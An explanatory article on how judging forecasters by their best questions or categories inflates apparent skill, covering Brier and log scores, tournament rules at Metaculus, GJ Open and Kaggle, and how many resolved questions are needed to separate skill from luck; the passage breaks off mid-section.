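# Best-subset scoring in forecasting tournaments: how selection inflates apparent skill when few questions have resolved

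## What is a forecasting track record, and what is its best subset?

Best-subset scoring means judging a forecaster on the questions, or the group of questions, that turned out best, once the outcomes are known. It makes forecasters look more accurate than they are. Sometimes people do it on purpose, as when a pundit keeps reposting three good calls and stops mentioning the rest. It can also happen without dishonesty, as when journalists look up who foresaw the last crash. An analyst who sorts forecasts by topic will always find some topic where the forecasts look best. The error is hardest to see in a short record, because chance affects the results more and a reader has fewer other forecasts to check against.

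### From question to score

In a forecasting tournament, organisers ask many people questions about future events, and they answer with probabilities. The best-known tournaments ran from 2011 to 2015, when IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, paid five university teams to find good ways of drawing predictions from crowds. One team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited volunteers and collected about 458,000 forecasts from over 4,300 people on more than 300 events in its first three years (Bo, Budescu and colleagues, 2017, *An IRT forecasting model*). A season lasted about nine months and had over 100 questions (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023, *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*). After each season, the project named the top 2% of performers superforecasters.

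A tournament question consists of a yes-or-no statement and a rule that names the source that will settle it. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) gives an example, dated 1 July 2026, that asks whether the first estimate of UK GDP growth for the second quarter will exceed the 0.6% first published for the first quarter. The question resolved on 13 August, when the Office for National Statistics released its estimate. Once a question has resolved, anyone can score the forecasts on it. Until then, they count neither for nor against the forecasters.

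The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Someone who said 80% gets (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 if it does not. The score for a whole record is the average over its questions, and lower is better. A person who always says 50% gets 0.25 whatever happens. Atanasov and Himmelstein, like many psychologists, use a version that runs from 0 to 2, so their numbers have to be halved to match the scale from 0 to 1.

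The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. For the same 80% forecast, it is ln 0.8 = −0.22 if the event happens and ln 0.2 = −1.61 if it does not. Scores closer to zero are better. The log and Brier scores differ most at the extremes. Moving from 99% to 99.9% raises the log score by 0.009 if the event happens and lowers it by 2.3 if it does not, according to the *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, a forecasting website. A forecast of 0% for something that then happens gets a log score of minus infinity, whereas the worst possible Brier score is 1.

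A forecaster's track record is all of their dated forecasts on resolved questions, including poor forecasts and ones they later revised. Suppose someone forecasts 40% for one day, 70% for the next two days and 80% on the last day, and the event happens. Their average Brier score over the four days is 0.145, but counting only the final 80% gives 0.04. Metaculus prevents this by counting every forecast in proportion to how long it stood.

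### Why honesty pays, and when it stops paying

Both scores are proper scoring rules, meaning a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating what they really believe. Some sensible-looking rules lack this property, such as scoring a forecast by the probability it gave to the actual outcome, with higher being better. Metaculus gives the example of forecasting whether a fair die will show a six. Under this rule, the honest forecast of one in six scores 0.72 on average, while a false forecast of 5% scores 0.80. Under the log score, the honest forecast does better, averaging −0.45 against −0.54.

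For the Brier score the proof takes one line. If an event has true probability p and the forecaster says q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The last term is zero only when q equals p, so forecasting anything other than the true probability worsens the expected score. This guarantee depends on counting both outcomes, each weighted by its probability. It no longer holds if the scorekeeper counts the question only when it comes out one way.

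The same formula shows why a fair comparison needs the same questions. The term p(1 − p) depends only on the question, so no forecaster can reduce it. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, compares a town where it rains on half of all days with one where it rains on one day in ten. A forecaster who knows only those frequencies scores 0.25 in the wet town and 0.09 in the dry one. (MacKay's article prints 0.5 for the wet town, which looks like a slip, since his own formula gives 0.25.) The forecaster in the dry town scores better only because rain there is easier to forecast.

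A forecaster's score can depend far more on the question than on the forecaster. In *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration*, Jenkins and Cardei (2026) gave seven AI models the same 40 questions, with a written briefing on each. Differences between questions accounted for 85.2% of the variation in Brier scores, and differences between models accounted for 0.5%. Seven models are too few to estimate the models' share precisely, and Jenkins and Cardei warn against generalising to leaderboards in general. On two other sets of questions, the models' share was higher, at 3.2% and 7.5%, but the questions still dominated.

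A relative score is a forecaster's score minus that of other forecasters, or of some baseline, on the same question. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) subtracts the crowd's Brier score, using the median of the preceding 11 forecasts by different people as the crowd's forecast. The Peer score on Metaculus is the average difference between one person's log score and everyone else's, times 100, so the Peer scores on any question add up to zero. ForecastBench, a benchmark for AI forecasters, estimates how hard each question was and adjusts scores for it. According to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), this adjustment favours a method that does well on hard questions over one that does well only on easy ones.

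### Skill is a long-run average

Skill is the relative score that a forecaster would average over very many questions of a stated kind. The kind must be stated because someone may forecast elections well and exchange rates poorly. Nobody observes this average. Atanasov and Himmelstein define skill similarly, as consistently strong performance relative to others across many questions.

*A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) expresses this idea mathematically. Let a forecaster's error be the root mean square difference between their probabilities and the true ones. When two people answer the same questions, the p(1 − p) terms cancel, and the expected difference between their average Brier scores is the difference between their squared errors. If one person's error is 10 percentage points and the other's is 20, the expected difference is 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.03 per question. But the Brier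 score of a single 80% forecast changes by 0.60 depending on whether the event happens, so a measured score is a noisy estimate of skill, especially when it covers few questions.

Nobody can check a forecaster's error directly, because the true probabilities can't be known. Scores on shared questions can still be used to estimate which forecaster is closer to the truth. *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) calls it "a deep question" whether anyone can estimate how close a given forecaster is in absolute terms.

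### Selecting after the outcome

A forecaster says 70% on each of ten questions, and seven resolve yes. The Brier score is 0.09 on each of those seven and 0.49 on each of the other three, for an average of 0.21. This is also the expected score for a 70% forecast when the true probability is 70%. Dropping the three misses lowers the average to 0.09.

People rarely say that they are dropping questions because they forecast them badly. They give a different reason for each one, such as that the wording was ambiguous, the event nearly happened, or they hadn't taken the forecast seriously. Some of these reasons are good, and a flawed question should be dropped. A fair test is whether the same person would have dropped it before learning the answer.

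A forecaster can also get the same 0.09 on a whole category, with no questions removed. Suppose five of the ten questions were about elections, and all five events happened, while the other five were about the economy, and two happened. The forecaster scores 0.09 on elections and 0.33 on the economy. Someone who sees these results and then introduces the forecaster as an election specialist has chosen a flattering category after the outcome. The forecasts don't support this description, because the forecaster gave 70% on every question.

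Dropping bad questions and choosing a flattering category are the two forms of best-subset scoring. In both, the outcomes decide which forecasts count.

The purest case is a category containing only dramatic events that occurred. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes how economists who had predicted the 2007–08 financial crisis received much attention and were readily credited with superior foresight. The paper then simulates the effect of focusing on extreme events. One forecaster makes the best possible use of the available information, and another always adds 2.5 to the same forecast, a huge bias for a quantity whose standard deviation is 1. Over all cases, the mean squared error is 0.67 for the first forecaster and 6.96 for the second. On the largest 5% of observations alone, the deliberately biased forecaster does better, with an error of 1.61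 against 2.12.

If a critic scores yes-or-no questions only when the event happened, the Brier score reduces to (1 − q)², where q is the forecast probability, and a forecaster can get the best score by saying 100% every time. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) argues that even sorting forecasts by whether the event happened biases the evaluation.

Evaluators can still look at categories. Lerch and colleagues find no such problem when an evaluator groups cases by what the forecaster predicted. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) applies that principle to AI systems, sorting questions by difficulty and disagreement, both computed from the forecasts alone. Categories fixed in advance are also safe if the evaluator reports all of them, but picking the best one afterwards is best-subset scoring.

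### Choosing the questions, and choosing the forecaster

Forecasters can also select before the outcome, by answering some questions and skipping others. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) show in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that a forecaster whose average Brier score is 0.09 should skip every question whose probability lies between 10% and 90% to protect that average, even if she knows the probability exactly. Her expected score is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 at either end of that range and higher inside it, reaching 0.25 for a fair coin toss. Bo and colleagues mention a very easy kind of question, political races in which one candidate runs unopposed. Participants in the Good Judgment Project could choose their questions freely, and almost 66% of the possible forecasts are missing from its data.

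This inflates apparent ability, but it is not best-subset scoring, because the forecaster commits to her answers before the outcomes are known and every question she answers counts, however it resolves. The problem is that her score mixes skill with the difficulty of the questions. Bo and colleagues give the example of two financial analysts, one covering car makers and the other telecoms. If their Brier scores differ, it may simply be because one industry is more predictable.

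Relative scores remove much, but not all, of this distortion. Suppose the crowd's forecast is 5% and a forecaster knows the event will not happen. Answering 0% improves on the crowd's score by only 0.0025, so if her usual edge is larger, answering lowers her average. Adding up relative scores instead of averaging them removes this incentive to skip such questions. Metaculus tournaments do this and give each unanswered question a zero.

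A forecaster's choice of questions also carries some information about skill. Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues (2017), in *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment*, found that good forecasters tend to answer more questions than bad ones, and that a model of ability can use this pattern. Skipping a question should not always be treated as evasion.

Picking the best of many forecasters is different because it selects among people and counts the winner's whole record. MacKay won his mathematics department's tournament for the 2010 football World Cup by 0.002 in average Brier score over 64 matches, and he concludes that he had probably been lucky. The winner's true skill tends to be lower than the winning score suggests, an effect known as the winner's curse.

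Aldous simulated 300 contestants answering 100 questions, with typical errors spread evenly from 0 to 30 percentage points. The winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate contestant. The most accurate contestants never won because they all gave nearly the same probabilities and so got nearly the same score, while a few of the many less accurate contestants had errors that happened to lean towards the actual outcomes. The result was different when even the best contestants were typically off by 15 points, with winners coming mostly from the upper ranks of accuracy. Aldous also concedes that his model leaves out the tendency of real contestants, who read the same news, to err in the same direction.

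Best-subset scoring and the winner's curse can affect the same result. For example, the person called "the best election forecaster in the tournament" may be the luckiest of 300 people, judged only on the category where that person was luckiest.

### What makes a record sparse

A track record is sparse if it holds little evidence about skill, and the number of forecasts in it is a poor guide to how sparse it is. If someone has published 200 predictions and six have resolved, only those six can be scored. Frequent updates do not help either, because fifty revisions on one question still concern one outcome.

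Even when every question has resolved, a record can be sparse because very few of the events happened. Suppose two forecasters answer 100 questions about rare disasters, one saying 1% on every question and the other 0.1%. If no disaster occurs, the forecaster who said 0.1% has the better score, but a single disaster would put the other ahead on both the Brier and log scores.

A track record can also mislead when its questions share a cause. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, imagine somebody in 2023 forecasting US politics in 2025, when the presidential election is an even bet. A calibrated forecaster would hedge, while a gambler would pick a winner and make every other prediction as if that candidate had already won. Suppose the election result decides twenty questions. Answering 50% on all of them guarantees a Brier score of 0.25.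 Giving 90% to every outcome that would follow from one candidate's victory scores 0.01 half of the time and 0.81 the other half. The gambler's expected score of 0.41 is much worse, but he has an even chance of producing what looks like twenty brilliant forecasts.

Tournament organisers know that correlated questions are a problem. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) lists independent outcomes among the primary qualities of a good question set, and Metaculus usually changes a question's weight when it finds that the question is highly correlated with others in the same tournament. Nobody makes this adjustment to an individual's public record. Linked questions also tend to fall under one topic heading, so forecasts in that category are right or wrong together, which makes it easy to pick out a high-scoring category afterwards. A gambler who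 picked one side in each of five unrelated elections, with an even chance of being right each time, and answered each election's linked questions to match would have at least one near-perfect category 31 times out of 32.

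## How much does counting only the best questions raise a score?

A person with no skill calls ten coin flips and afterwards shows only five of the calls. The person can show a perfect five out of five whenever at least five calls were right, which happens 62% of the time. Someone who has to choose which five calls to show before the flips gets all five right only 3% of the time.

A longer record does little to stop selection from inflating a score. An unskilled caller has a 54% chance of getting at least 50 of 100 coin flips right, and can then show 50 correct calls out of 50. If the 50 flips had been named in advance, the chance of getting them all right would be about one in a quadrillion. Luck evens out in the average of a whole record, which is why readers tend to trust long ones, but someone who picks questions afterwards can leave out those where their luck was bad.

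### Keeping the best half

Probability forecasts are rarely just right or wrong, so the general calculation uses relative Brier scores, with the sign reversed so that higher is better. Suppose a forecaster is exactly as good as the crowd, so that these scores average 0 over very many questions. Their standard deviation, s, measures how widely they vary from one question to the next. Suppose also that the questions are independent and that the scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve).

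With ten questions, the best score will on average be 1.54s above zero, and the next four will be 1.00s, 0.66s, 0.38s and 0.12s above it. The mean of these five is 0.74s. With very many questions, the best half consists of everything above zero, and its mean is

2s ∫₀^∞ z φ(z) dz = 2φ(0)s = √(2/π) s ≈ 0.80s,

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution. Going from ten questions to a thousand therefore makes the inflation slightly worse. Over the same range, the typical chance error in the average of the whole record falls from 0.32s to 0.03s. If the forecaster has a real edge over the crowd, the inflation comes on top of it.

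On the Brier scale, s might be around 0.1. A forecaster who says 55% where the crowd says 45%, on questions that are even bets, gains or loses 0.10 against the crowd on each one. With s at 0.1, keeping only the best half of the questions adds about 0.08 to the forecaster's apparent advantage. That is more than twice the true gap between a forecaster whose error is 10 percentage points and one whose error is 20, which is only 0.03 per question.

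The inflation is smaller when fewer questions are dropped. If someone keeps the best fraction f of a long record, the score rises by φ(z)s/f, where s is the standard deviation of the question scores, φ is the standard normal density, and z is the cut-off, in standard deviations from the mean, that a fraction f of the scores exceeds. Dropping the worst tenth adds about 0.2s. Keeping only the best tenth adds 1.75s, and a pundit who mentions only three calls out of thirty is doing roughly that.

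### Choosing the best category

An analyst who picks a forecaster's best category has less freedom, because each category brings its misses along with its hits. Suppose a record of n questions falls into five equal categories. Each category's average then has a standard deviation of s/√(n/5). The highest of five independent normal draws lies on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the inflation is

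1.16s × √(5/n).

That comes to 0.52s with 25 questions and 0.12s with 500. A longer record reduces this kind of inflation at the same rate as it reduces ordinary chance error.

| Questions in the record | Typical error of the whole average, up or down | Added by choosing the best of five categories | Added by keeping the best half of the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.22s | 0.58s | 0.77s |
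| 100 | 0.10s | 0.26s | 0.79s |
| 500 | 0.04s | 0.12s | 0.80s |

The protection depends on the categories being few and large. If the analyst cuts 100 questions into twenty categories of five instead of five categories of twenty, the inflation rises from 0.26s to 0.84s, which is more than keeping the best half would add. There are more categories to choose from, and each rests on fewer questions. Anyone who tries sorting a record by topic, then by region, then by how far ahead the forecasts looked, gets through twenty categories quickly. (Overlapping categories count for somewhat less, since their averages rise and fall together.)

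Having many questions also protects less against this inflation when the questions share a cause. Suppose the scores of any two questions in the same category have a correlation of 0.2. With 500 questions in five categories, choosing the best category then adds 0.53s to the score instead of 0.12s, about as much as with 25 independent questions.

### Lopsided scores and rare events

Relative scores on yes-or-no questions don't follow a bell curve, since each question can produce only two scores for a given pair of forecasts. For a forecaster who says 55% against the crowd's 45%, every score is either +0.10 or −0.10. In a long record, the best half contains only gains, so keeping it adds 0.10, or 1.0s, compared with 0.80s under the normal formula. This increase of one standard deviation is the most that keeping the best half can add on average, whatever the distribution of scores.

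When scores are lopsided, dropping a few very bad questions can also raise the average as much as dropping half the record. Suppose a forecaster gains a little on 95% of questions and loses a lot on the other 5%, with an overall average of zero. Over a long record, dropping the worst 5% of questions adds 0.23s to the average, about twice what it would add if the scores were normally distributed. Keeping only the best half adds the same 0.23s.

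When events are rare, one question can account for most of a forecaster's average score. Suppose a forecaster gives 2% to each of 20 events and one of them happens. The 19 that didn't happen score 0.0004 each and the one that did scores 0.96, for an average of 0.048. If the forecaster excludes that one question as a freak event, the average drops by a factor of 121, to 0.0004.

Dropping the question can also reverse a ranking. On the same 20 events, a forecaster who said 5% each time scores 0.0475, slightly better than the 0.0484 of the forecaster who said 2%. A forecaster who said 0% each time comes last with 0.05. Without the event that happened, the 0% forecaster has a perfect score, the 2% forecaster comes second, and the 5% forecaster comes last with 0.0025.

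The forecaster's excuse has some merit. If all 20 events really had a 2% chance and were independent, at least one would happen a third of the time, so a single one doesn't prove bad judgment. That is a reason to judge the forecasts leniently, but not to leave out the bad question, which is the only one on which caution could have improved the score.

### Why the best answer is no longer the honest one

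The selection described so far happens after the forecasts are made. But a forecaster who knows in advance that only the best results will count has a reason to forecast differently.

Imagine a contest with two questions that counts only the better of a forecaster's two scores. She believes that each event has a 50% chance, independently of the other. If she says so, her score is 0.25 whatever happens. If she gives both questions the same higher probability q, her better score is (1 − q)² unless neither event happens, which has a probability of one in four. Her expected score is

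0.75(1 − q)² + 0.25q²,

and it is lowest at q = 75%, where it equals 0.1875. That figure is the probability that at least one of the two events happens, which is all that matters to her when she needs only one good result. The log score has the same optimum.

She does better still if she answers the two questions differently. Saying 100% on one and 50% on the other gives her a score of 0 if the first event happens and 0.25 if it doesn't, for an average of 0.125. No pair of answers beats this one. So a rule that counts only the best k results is not proper, and the distortion is substantial, since she does best by claiming certainty about a coin toss.

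The temptation to claim false certainty grows with the number of questions. If a contest counts the best five of ten coin flips, saying 100% on all ten gives an expected Brier score of 0.12. If it counts the best 50 of 100, the expected score falls to 0.04. A forecaster who honestly says 50% gets 0.25 in both contests. If every question counted, saying 100% would score 0.50 on average, twice as bad as saying 50%.

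Counting only each forecaster's best questions can be unfair even when the rule applies to everyone, because it improves some scores more than others. Suppose a tournament has very many questions, each with a 50% chance of happening, and half of the events happen. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 50% every time scores 0.25 on both the whole record and the best half. A less accurate forecaster who says 60% every time scores 0.26 on the whole record but 0.16 on the best half, and so ranks first under the best-half rule. In a short tournament, chance might occasionally put the more accurate forecaster ahead, but in a very long one the less accurate forecaster is practically certain to win.

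Prestige and prizes can also create this incentive. In a comment on Sempere's post about incentive problems in tournaments, David Manheim points out that doing well often brings prestige, while doing badly brings no matching penalty. He argues that a proper scoring rule then encourages forecasters to take risks. Awarding prizes only to the top places has a similar effect, because forecasters can often raise their chance of having the highest score by reporting more extreme beliefs (Krause 2021).

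### Contests that forgive the worst result

A large tournament that counts only each forecaster's best few questions is still hypothetical, but milder versions exist. In one contest, people try to place a forecast as close as possible to the next tornado. According to its rules page, *rules scoring*, the contest drops everyone's worst forecast at the end of each season.

Dropping a single result has little effect on the average over a long season if no result is far worse than the others. With normally distributed scores, it adds 0.17s to an average over ten forecasts and 0.03s to an average over 100. In the example of 20 rare events above, by contrast, dropping one question removes almost the entire score.

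Other contests let people enter several times and count only their best entry. Kaggle, a website that hosts data-analysis contests, has run one on the American college basketball championship. Entrants gave a probability for every possible game and were ranked by a version of the log score on the 63 games that were played. For several years, each entrant could submit two sets of forecasts, and only the better one counted.

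Lopez, one of the winners of the 2014 contest, describes in *On log-loss and scoring the NCAA tournament* how he and his partner later exploited this. They entered the same model twice and changed only the prediction for the final. One entry gave a 100% chance to whichever team came from the left side of the draw, and the other gave 100% to whichever came from the right, so one of them was certain to get a perfect score for that game. In Lopez's simulations of the 2014 tournament, this roughly doubled their chance of winning, though he found the practice somewhat disingenuous.

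Kaggle chose between whole entries rather than individual questions. Because the two entries differed only in their answer for the final, the effect was the same as letting the entrants choose that answer after the game was played.

One entrant in the 2014 contest went further and cheated. He submitted the same forecasts under several names, but on each sheet he changed one game to predict an upset with certainty. When the outsider Mercer beat Duke, a typical entry took a penalty of about 3 on that game, and the sheet on which he had predicted it took none. According to Lopez, that sheet finished ahead of Lopez's own entry, and Lopez and his partner won only because Kaggle disqualified the man. The rule allowing two entries seems to have ended since. According to *Kaggle Competition*, a guide to the 2026 contest, entrants may upload five files a day but must select one to count.

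IARPA also counted only the best of several attempts in its GF Challenge, a contest for forecasting methods, but it set minimum requirements for winning. To win one of the main prizes, an entrant's best method had to answer at least 70% of the questions and earn a positive relative score on more than half of those it attempted. Near the end, IARPA added half-value prizes in case fewer than five methods met this standard, and lowered the required share of positive scores for these prizes to one third.

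Choosing among whole methods inflates a score much less than choosing among questions. If an entrant ran five equally good and unrelated methods on 100 questions, the best one's average would be about 0.12s too high. Methods by the same entrant are usually similar, which makes the figure smaller. A minimum participation rate also limits the inflation by preventing a method from winning on a handful of questions.

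### What happens to the questions nobody answered

Most tournaments don't drop bad results, but every tournament with voluntary participation has to decide how to score a missing answer. The simplest choice is to ignore it and average over the questions the person answered.

GJ Open, a public forecasting site that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, does this for the main Brier score on a forecaster's profile. However, GJ Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* explains that forecasters cannot delete a forecast or withdraw from a question, because they might otherwise withdraw once a bad score became likely. They can still protect a good average by choosing which questions to start on.

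Forecasters can expect a better average Brier score if they skip uncertain questions, and Sempere and Lawsen also prove that some forecasts are certain to worsen the average. If a forecaster's average is 0.09, the square of 0.3, any forecast between 30% and 70% will worsen it, however the question resolves. A 40% forecast, for example, scores 0.16 at best.

Ranking people by their average relative score can also favor those who answered few questions. When Metaculus redesigned its leaderboards, it first tried ranking people by their average Peer score. The people at the top had answered fewer than five questions each and had been extremely lucky. Metaculus then required at least 30 questions, and the new leaders had answered between 30 and 40. Wherever it set the threshold, the top places went to people just above it.

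The chance error in an average over n questions is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the score on a single question, so the people with the fewest questions tend to have the most extreme averages. The basketball website Cleaning the Glass had this problem when its minimum was five questions. According to its *Predict Scoring FAQ*, the top of the leaderboard was full of people who had said 0% or 100% and been right.

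Metaculus settled on adding imaginary questions with a score of 0 until each person has 40 questions. Someone who averages +60 on four questions now scores 240 / 40 = +6, while someone who averages +20 on 40 questions keeps the +20. The chance error in the four-question record falls from 0.5s to 0.05s. This prevents anyone from reaching the top on four lucky answers, but a skilled newcomer's score takes longer to reflect their skill.

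### Adding up instead of averaging

In March 2024, Metaculus adopted its current tournament rule, which adds up a forecaster's Peer scores and counts each skipped question as zero. It pays each forecaster in proportion to the square of that sum, or nothing if the sum is negative. A loss on one question stays in the sum even if the forecaster skips later ones.

Sylvain's announcement, *Introducing Simpler, Fairer Tournament Scores*, gives an example with 30 questions and $1,000 in prizes. An excellent forecaster averages +40, for a total of 1,200, and wins $762. An equally accurate forecaster who joins halfway through gets half that total and wins $190. A third, who averages +10, wins $48, and two forecasters with negative scores win nothing.

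The late arrival's prize depends on a sum that combines accuracy with participation, so a total of 600 isn't evidence of half the skill. Someone who answers half of the questions now keeps 25% of the full prize, compared with about 39% under Metaculus's previous rule.

Metaculus could have added up scores measured against chance instead of against other forecasters. Sylvain argues against this in *New Tournament Scoring* because easy questions would distort the prizes. If a tournament added five questions as easy as whether the sun will rise tomorrow, a forecaster's total against chance might rise from 1,200 to 1,700, which doubles its square, even though the new questions took no skill to answer. The forecaster's total Peer score wouldn't change, because everybody would give the same answer.

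Metaculus calls its rule "essentially proper" when a tournament has enough independent questions, and the squaring explains why it needs that condition. If a forecaster's Peer scores average m with a standard deviation of s, the total over n questions has mean nm and variance ns². Its expected square is

n²m² + ns².

The term n²m² grows with a forecaster's average score, and ns² grows with how much the scores vary, which a forecaster can increase by exaggerating. If s is four times m, the variance term is 1.6 times as large as the skill term with ten questions, but only 0.16 times as large with 100. Metaculus's rule therefore still rewards exaggeration, but only slightly in a tournament with many questions. This calculation leaves out the zero prize for negative totals and the effect of other people's scores.

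One drawback of giving 0 for an unanswered question is that a person with nothing to add can usually score higher by copying the crowd's forecast, because the combined forecast is better than most of its members' forecasts. Sempere and Lawsen prove this for relative Brier scores measured against the average forecaster. When they wrote, they believed someone could enter the top 100 on Metaculus within a few months by copying the crowd on every question. Many Metaculus tournaments now hide the crowd's forecast for a period after a question opens.

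Another remedy is to treat a missing answer as if the person had entered the crowd's median forecast, so that copying the median earns nothing extra. Before 2024, Metaculus did this by scoring everyone against the median and giving 0 for any day without a forecast. But the median is very hard to beat, so most people had negative scores, which many found demoralising. Metaculus then switched to measuring people against the average participant, which made positive scores more common but also rewarded some imitation.

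### When the outcome decides how much a day counts

A scoring rule can favour exaggeration without dropping any questions if a forecast counts for more under one outcome than under the other. GJ Open multiplies a forecaster's relative score on a question by the share of days on which they had an active forecast. Sempere and Lawsen show that this weighting, which seems to modestly reward taking part early, breaks the incentive to be honest.

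In their example, an event has a 10% chance of happening, and if it happens it does so after two weeks. Otherwise the question stays open for a year and resolves no. A forecaster enters a probability q for the first two weeks and 0% after that. If the event happens, those two weeks are the entire life of the question and count in full. If it doesn't, they count for only 2 weeks out of 52. The expected score is

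0.1(1 − q)² + 0.9 × (2/52)q²,

which is lowest when q is 74%. A forecaster who believes 10% should say 74%, because the rule shrinks the penalty for a false alarm to a twenty-sixth of its proper size.

Metaculus avoids this by fixing the weights in advance. If a question resolves early, each remaining day until the scheduled closing date counts as a 0 in the average. Without these zeros, the early days would carry more weight whenever the event happened, though people sometimes complain that the zeros leave them with a small score for a correct forecast.

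### The case for leniency

Organisers have reasons to tolerate some of these distortions. A developer at Cultivate Labs, which builds the software behind GJ Open, replied to Sempere's post that getting people to forecast at all had been a "much, much bigger problem" than how they chose their questions. He thought more participation would improve the accuracy of the crowd's forecast more than further work on the scoring would. That is a good argument if the tournament is meant to produce a crowd forecast, but a weaker one when somebody uses the scores to decide which individual to believe.

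Dropping each forecaster's worst result can also keep people in the contest, since someone who loses any chance of winning the season over one typing error or badly misread question may stop forecasting. But the scorekeeper can't tell a typing error from a confident mistake from the score alone, and dropping both helps overconfident forecasters most.

Missed questions are easier to excuse than wrong forecasts. A relative score of 0 for a missed question already excuses someone who was on holiday, without changing how the forecasts they did make are counted. Under the tornado contest's 2023 rules, *General Pointers*, people could likewise skip any day but were told not to expect a reward for it.

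Metaculus has also considered letting forecasters exclude questions of their choice from their average Peer score. They would have to make a final choice before their first forecast on a question. Forecasters could still pick questions that suited them, so their averages would reflect only the kinds of questions they picked. But they could try unfamiliar topics without risking their ranking, and they could not exclude a question after forecasting it badly.

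## How many resolved questions does it take to tell skill from luck?

Counting every question stops a forecaster from hiding bad results, but luck still affects the score. Its effect averages out over more questions, while the inflation from dropping the worst half of a record does not. With errors of ordinary size, it takes hundreds of questions for luck to average out.

### Uncertainty, luck and error

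Let X be 1 if an event happens and 0 if it doesn't, let p be its true probability, and let q be the forecast. Because X² = X, the Brier score (X − q)² equals X(1 − 2q) + q². Replacing the first X with p + (X − p) and rearranging gives

(X − q)² = p(1 − p) + (1 − 2q)(X − p) + (q − p)².

The first and last terms make up the expected score. The first, p(1 − p), is unavoidable, and the last, (q − p)², is the penalty for giving the wrong probability. The middle term is luck, which averages zero and is the only part that depends on the outcome. MacKay, who uses this identity to compare luck with skill, points out that the luck term is always zero for a forecaster who says 50%, because 1 − 2q is then zero.

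An 80% forecast for an event whose true probability is 70% has an expected Brier score of 0.22, of which 0.21 is unavoidable and 0.01 is the penalty for the forecaster's error. Luck has a much larger effect than this error. It lowers the score by 0.18, to 0.04, if the event happens and raises it by 0.42, to 0.64, if it doesn't.

MacKay calculates how long such a mistake can go unnoticed. Suppose every event has an even chance. Someone who knows this says 50% each time and scores 0.25. A rival who is always 10 points off, saying 40% on some questions and 60% on others, has an expected score that is worse by 0.01 per question, but luck varies his score on each question with a standard deviation of 0.1. Over 100 questions, the standard deviation of his average score falls to 0.01, the same size as his expected disadvantage, so he still gets the better score about 16% of the time, by leaning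 the right way on at least 56 questions. Over 400 questions, the standard deviation falls to 0.005, and he wins about 2% of the time.

The same calculation works for other probabilities. If one forecaster knows the true probability and the other is off by d, the difference in their luck on a question is 2(p − q)(X − p). The penalty reaches two standard deviations of the average difference after

n = 16p(1 − p)/d²

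questions, which leaves the worse forecaster roughly a 2% chance of winning. On even bets, that means 100 questions for an error of 20 points, 400 for 10 points and 1,600 for 5 points.

In practice, both forecasters will be somewhat wrong. Suppose one is typically 10 points off and the other 20, again on even bets. The gap between their scores takes about 220 questions to reach two standard deviations if their errors point in unrelated directions, but about 45 if their errors always point in the same direction. Fewer questions are needed in the second case because much of the luck affects both scores equally and cancels out when they are compared. Paired tests are useful because of this cancellation.

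Sports tournaments are usually too short to tell skill from luck. *Wisdom of the crowds forecasting the 2018 FIFA Men's World Cup* (2020) treats one entrant's probabilities as the true ones and simulates longer contests by drawing repeatedly from the tournament's 64 matches. Even with perfect probabilities, the entrant who had actually won needed about 576 matches to win 95% of the time, and the entrant who had come third needed about 1,024. MacKay's tournament also had 64 matches, and he judges that its scores could place the top 15 to 20 people only to within three to five ranks.

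### When the events are rare

Suppose 5% of the events in some category happen. One forecaster correctly says 5% each time, and another says 1%. In 20 questions, there is a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that nothing happens and the forecaster who said 1% scores better, though a single event would reverse the result.

The expected gap between these two forecasters is only 0.04² = 0.0016 per question. By the formula above, it reaches two standard deviations after 16 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.0016 = 475 questions. About 24 of those events should happen, and the comparison depends mainly on how many do. Even for a forecaster who always says 0%, the expected Brier gap would take 304 questions to reach two standard deviations.

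Separating a forecaster who always says 5% from one who always says 1% takes about 300 questions with the log score, instead of 475 with the Brier score. When two people each give the same probability every time, their ranking depends only on how many of the events happen. The 5% forecaster ranks higher under the Brier score if more than 3% of the events happen, and under the log score if more than about 2.5% do. If none of 20 events happens, the 1% forecaster ranks higher under both scores, so switching to the log score doesn't help.

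The log score also doesn't always need fewer questions. If the mistaken forecaster says 10% instead of 1%, the log score needs about 380 questions and the Brier score about 300. For errors that are small compared with the probability, the two need almost the same number. The log score penalises an error more heavily near 0% and 100%, but luck also affects the score more there.

Mixing rare events with even bets can also distort rankings, because the even bets dominate the average score. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions with a 50% chance and 50 with a 5% chance. A forecaster who foresees every rare event perfectly but knows nothing special about the others averages about 0.125. Another has no insight into the rare events but lowers the score on the even bets from 0.25 to 0.15. This forecaster averages about 0.10 and ranks higher, even if the rare events are the ones that matter.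 For that reason, *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* excludes unlikely events with large consequences from its analysis of squared error.

MacKay describes a proper score that might suit an earthquake forecaster better. A forecaster who gives an earthquake probability q scores 1 − q in every period, plus ln q if an earthquake strikes. Someone who says one in ten gives up a tenth of a point in a quiet period, but loses only a further 2.3 points in an earthquake, compared with 13.8 for someone who says one in a million. This makes caution worth the points it loses in quiet periods. But the record isn't much more informative, since separating 5% from 1% under this score still takes about 300 questions.

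### Twenty questions that are worth two

All these figures assume that the questions are independent. Suppose instead that the scores on any two questions have a correlation of r. If each score has a standard deviation of s, the variance of the average over n questions is

(s²/n)(1 + (n − 1)r).

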